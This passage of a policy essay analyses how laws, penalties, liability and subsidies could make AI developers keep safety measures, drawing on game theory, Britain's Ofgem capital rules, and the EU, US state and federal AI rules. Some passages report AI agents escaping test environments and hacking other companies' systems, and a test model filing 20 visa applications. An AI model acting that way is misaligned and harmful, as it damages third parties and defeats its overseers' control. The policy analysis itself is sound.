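Only governments can bring Chinese developers into an agreement, and in 2026 the American and Chinese governments began to talk about AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei welcomed the channel. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke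 reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). China, in its account of the talks, said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Neither government has announced a limit on how capable its companies' models may become or how fast they may advance, or a way for the other government to check compliance with such a limit.

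The Chinese government may be more open to such a limit than American critics of a slowdown assume. In September, Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having second thoughts like those of the American developers. Two months later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay warning that explosive growth in AI's abilities could threaten human survival. If both governments believe this, they may be in an assurance game, in which each has reason to hold back if it can see the other doing so. At present a channel for incidents lets one side warn the other after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't let either side see how fast the other is developing AI.

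## Legal requirements that bind every developer

Unlike the White House Accord, a law can require every developer it covers to take the same safety measure and punish any that drops it. Each developer can then keep the measure without falling behind a rival that skips it. By December 2026 the European Union had a law of this kind, though with gaps. The American state laws mostly required developers to publish a safety policy and follow it.

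### How large the penalty must be

In the two-developer prisoner's dilemma where losing is worth 40, a developer gains 0.9 by cutting the safety measure if its rival keeps it, and 5.1 if its rival cuts it too. If the law adds an expected penalty above 5.1 for cutting it, each developer does better to keep the measure whatever its rival does. Both are then better off, and the chance of disaster falls from 20% to 5%. Developers in this position should therefore want such a law, although each would prefer one that bound only its rival.

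The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, so a regulator that rarely catches violations needs much larger fines. The last column applies this calculation to the developer that would gain $300 million by skipping a month of tests.

| Chance of being caught and fined | Fine needed in the two-developer example | Fine needed to deter a $300 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | More than 5.1 | More than $300 million |
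| 50% | More than 10.2 | More than $600 million |
| 20% | More than 25.5 | More than $1.5 billion |
| 5% | More than 102 | More than $6 billion |

If regulators have a 5% chance of catching a violation, the fine in the two-developer example would have to exceed 100, which is everything the winner gets. A government cannot collect more than a company has. If the required fine is larger than that, the government has to catch more violations or use another penalty, such as a ban on sales.

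A law also works badly if it covers only some competitors. Like a promise by one developer, it then removes only part of the danger and leaves the developer that keeps the measure at a disadvantage. A government can apply the law to every model sold in its territory, wherever the developer is based, but this gives it little control over Chinese open-weight models that people download from elsewhere.

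A law can fail to prevent harm even if every developer obeys it. For example, a law that requires filters on released models would not prevent harm from an agent that escapes during training.

### When every firm must hedge

Economists have a theory of compulsory hedging but little evidence. *Hedging to market‐wide shocks and competitive selection* (Friberg and Trygg Kupersmidt, 2023) models an industry that faces a large market-wide shock. Firms differ in efficiency, and each pays a sunk cost to enter. When hedging is voluntary, only the most efficient firms hedge. This fits the evidence that strong firms hedge most, but not the usual theory that weak firms should.

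Competition in the model is weakest when no firm can hedge, stronger when hedging is voluntary, and strongest when it is compulsory. So a rule that forces every firm to pay for protection need not weaken competition. But stronger competition may not mean more competitors, because hedging changes how low a firm's costs must be for it to operate, and compulsory hedging may work partly by keeping inefficient firms out. The model concerns a shock to the firms themselves, while much of the harm from AI could fall on other people.

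### Britain's rules after the energy collapse

Britain's energy market offers a practical test of requirements that bind every firm. Ofgem, the energy regulator, tightened its rules after suppliers with little capital collapsed in 2021 and left households to pay. Since May 2023, every supplier has had to keep enough capital and cash to meet its expected bills. Since September 2023, a supplier has also had to tell Ofgem if its cash falls below 20% of its household customers' credit balances, and Ofgem can then order it to set some of that money aside.

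The most precise rule took effect in March 2025. It sets a target of £115 in net assets per customer and a minimum of zero, as the journalist Nicholas Earl reported. A supplier below the target may not seek new customers or pay dividends until Ofgem approves a credible plan for reaching it. The ban on seeking new customers suits a market in which risky suppliers grew by undercutting safer ones, because it stops that growth. It also works on suppliers that can't afford a fine.

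Most of the recent figures below come from Ofgem's *Supplier Financial Resilience Report 2026* (2026).

| | Around the crisis | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier failures | 29 (July 2021 to May 2022) | 2 (year to March 2026) |
| Households whose supplier failed | Nearly 4 million | 95,000 |
| Household suppliers' combined net assets | −£1.7 billion (December 2022) | £5.9 billion (March 2026) |
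| Suppliers' unpaid debts to a renewable energy scheme | £218 million (2020–21) | £23 million (2024–25) |

The new rules probably explain only part of the improvement. Suppliers' net assets rose by £5.3 billion during 2023, more than a year before the capital target took effect. They made an operating profit of £2.6 billion that year, after losing £1.7 billion in 2022. The figures stop in March 2026, just as the war with Iran began to disrupt energy supplies, so they provide little evidence of how suppliers would cope with another shock like that of 2021.

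The target is also small compared with the cost of a failure. Excluding Bulb's, the 2021–22 failures cost about £1,100 per customer Ofgem had to move, though much of that came from the price cap. Owners now have something to lose by gambling, but other people could still bear most of a large loss.

Ofgem issued its first formal order over the capital and cash requirements in April 2025, when it banned Tomato Energy from seeking customers. Tomato closed in November, and its 15,000 household customers moved to British Gas. Suppliers' own reports have not always been reliable. One supplier reported in March 2025 that it met the capital target, but Ofgem later found that it did not.

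Rivals complained that Octopus kept taking on customers while it was below Ofgem's capital target, according to Traders Union's *Octopus Energy says it has met Ofgem capital buffer target*. Octopus's chief executive, Greg Jackson, called the rules too crude. Octopus did not necessarily break them, because a supplier with an approved plan may keep growing. But Ofgem does not publish which suppliers are below the target or what they have agreed to do, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it treats large and small suppliers alike.

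In June 2022 the National Audit Office warned that high wholesale prices and the price cap had stifled some competition. The warning predates the capital rules, so it is not evidence that those rules weakened competition. Newcomers have been rare since then, with Ofgem granting only four licences to supply households in the four years to March 2026, though seven companies were applying at the end of that period.

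Stricter entry rules have probably kept some companies out, as Ofgem intended, but the existing suppliers still seem to compete hard. Their average operating profit fell from £26 per household customer in 2024 to £5.31 in 2025, which Ofgem attributes to stronger price competition and cheaper wholesale energy.

### What the AI rules require

| Rule | Safety measure or published policy? | Penalty |
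|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Safety measures for the most powerful models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sales in the EU |
| EU code of practice | A safety framework that signatories agree to follow | None of its own, but signatories use it to show that they obey the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly a published policy, which the developer must then follow | Up to $1 million per violation |
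| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mainly a published policy, which the developer must then follow | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House testing plan | Formally neither, since testing is voluntary | None announced |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Neither, unless it leads to an order against a company | Fines for breaking an order |

#### The European Union

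The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Any developer that sells such a model in the EU must test it, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. But the Act does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk may remain.

A code of practice published in July 2025 adds detail to the EU AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and then test whether their models stay within that limit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but it still has to obey the Act.

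In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the largest fine, at 3%, would be $1.5 billion. A fine that size would deter the developer from skipping tests to gain $300 million if its chance of paying the full amount were above 20%.

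The fine would not be enough if the prize were larger. Suppose winning the two-developer race is worth $100 billion. Cutting the safety measure then gains a developer $5.1 billion if its rival cuts it too, which is more than three times the largest fine. If the rival keeps the measure, the gain is only $0.9 billion, and a 60% chance of the fine would cancel it. So the fine could turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but could not guarantee that both developers keep the measure.

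Losing the European market could cost a developer much more. Suppose Europe provides a fifth of the prize. A developer that cuts the measure alongside its rival has a 40% chance of winning safely, and a ban would then cost it $20 billion in European business, for an average loss of $8 billion. The threat of a ban would deter the developer if the Commission imposed one in about two-thirds of cases, but it is uncertain whether the Commission would cut European businesses off from a leading model.

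On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, in what may be its first big case. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts such tests because they are research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Act does not cover one of the dangers that led Amodei to call for a slowdown.

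#### California and New York

California's law, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, so publishing one was hardly a new burden. The law adds a penalty for breaking the framework, but at $1 million per violation, it is tiny next to a gain of $300 million, even if the state catches every violation.

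A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California's law makes it harder to break a promise secretly, but it does not stop a developer from withdrawing one openly. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. An earlier version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

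Congress could still override both laws. A draft federal bill in June 2026 would have suspended some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

#### The White House

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order President Trump issued on 2 June, sets out the federal testing plan. It directs officials to build a secret test of how well AI models can hack. If a model scores above a threshold, its developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorize a mandatory licence.

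The administration finished its plan for voluntary AI safety tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that an official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the plan was still unpublished on 10 September.

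Developers may not feel free to refuse. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes the plan as a "de facto" licensing system. The government can also put pressure on a company in other ways, as when the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. But de facto licensing is a weak guarantee of safety, because officials can drop it without changing any law. The tests also cover only hacking, so a model could pass them and still help someone make a biological weapon.

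In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess the tests, because they do not depend on AI developers for money and already work on secret projects.

The administration went further in October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported that AI companies would have to report such incidents. The White House task force on AI said they must also fix the problems, and called this mandatory rather than voluntary. The task force named no penalty for companies that refuse, according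 to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

The same task force has set deadlines for the accord that six companies signed in September. By 31 December, each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so a company could meet the auditor requirement just by signing a contract.

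#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Axios later reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which lets it act against a developer that misleads customers about its safeguards.

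The FTC normally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order that requires particular safeguards and seek fines if the company breaks the order. Such an order could force one developer to keep a safety measure while leaving its rivals free to cut theirs.

### Stronger bills before Congress

Three bills would give the federal government clearer powers. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

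- The FRONTIER Act relies on independent organizations to check developers and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act also relies on independent organizations, but requires a developer to get approval before it releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before a developer used them internally as well as before release, and the models would have to meet federal standards.

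The SAFE draft comes closest to the law in the two-developer example. It would cover the internal use of models, which the EU's research exemption may leave out, and could limit how fast developers increase their models' abilities. Evaluators inside a company should also catch more violations than officials who read its reports, so smaller penalties would be enough. In early December it was the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties, but most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

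### Liability and subsidies

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. The SAFE draft would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that hurt third parties.

Suppose a developer in the two-developer example must compensate outsiders if it causes a disaster. If its rival cuts the safety measure, keeping the measure lowers the developer's own chance of causing a disaster from 10% to 1.5%. This 8.5-percentage-point reduction lowers its expected liability by 5.1 if it would owe 60 for a disaster, so liability above 60 is enough to make it keep the measure. If a disaster costs outsiders 10,000, liability for less than 1% of the harm would be enough.

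But in this example a disaster leaves the developer with nothing, so it could not pay even 60. Limited liability protects its shareholders from having to cover the unpaid amount, as it protected the owners of British energy suppliers. To be able to pay, the developer would have to set the money aside in advance or buy insurance. A law could require either, much as Ofgem requires suppliers to hold capital.

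Liability is more useful for accidents that a developer can survive, such as an agent's attack on another company's computers. The victim has a reason to investigate and sue, so the government needs fewer inspectors. Liability works less well if nobody can trace the harm to a particular model. Courts are also slow, and a developer racing for a permanent lead may care little about a judgment several years away.

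A subsidy instead pays developers to keep the measure. Each of the two developers would need a payment of more than 5.1, and the government would still have to check that neither took the money and cut the measure. A legal penalty needs the same checks but doesn't require taxpayers to pay companies to comply.

Firms can buy more protection when it gets cheaper, as the American life insurers in *Hedging and Competition* did. Leading AI developers differ because a company like Anthropic can already afford testing.

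Help that saves time could do more for them. If government testers or shared secure facilities made a safety measure faster to carry out, a developer would gain less by skipping it. In the two-developer example, both would keep a measure that slowed them only a little, even without a penalty. Subsidies could also help small developers that cannot afford thorough tests, and encourage foreign developers not bound by the law to adopt safety measures.

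### Small firms, large firms and slow laws

The same requirement can take a much larger share of a small company's revenue. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of a developer that earns $50 billion a year, but 25% of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California largely does, or make the burden grow with size, as Ofgem's capital target does.

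Exemptions leave a gap, however, because a small company might train a dangerous model. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, then two years from now a developer could match a model at today's threshold with a ninth of the computing power. The law would not cover that developer, even though its model would be just as dangerous. A threshold based on what models can do would avoid this, but regulators would have to test many more models.

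Large companies may also shape the rules to keep competitors out. Cynics see a similar motive in the leading developers' slowdown, which Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, describes as the suspicion that they want to "pull up the drawbridge". Secrecy makes it easier to use rules this way. The White House order gives no public criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to powerful models, and Liu wants the government to publish some. Independent testers and published standards would let smaller companies see what they must do and challenge unequal treatment.

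The speed of AI development is harder to deal with. Ofgem's capital target took effect more than three years after the collapse that prompted it, and an AI law that took as long could come several generations of models too late. But Bengio and colleagues warn that acting early can entrench measures that do not work.

Lawmakers can reduce both risks by putting the basic duty in the law and letting a regulator update the details. The EU can revise its code of practice without rewriting the AI Act, and the SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model almost immediately. But the more a regulator can change, the more developers have to gain by lobbying it. A limit on how fast models may improve would also help, by giving regulators more time between generations of models.
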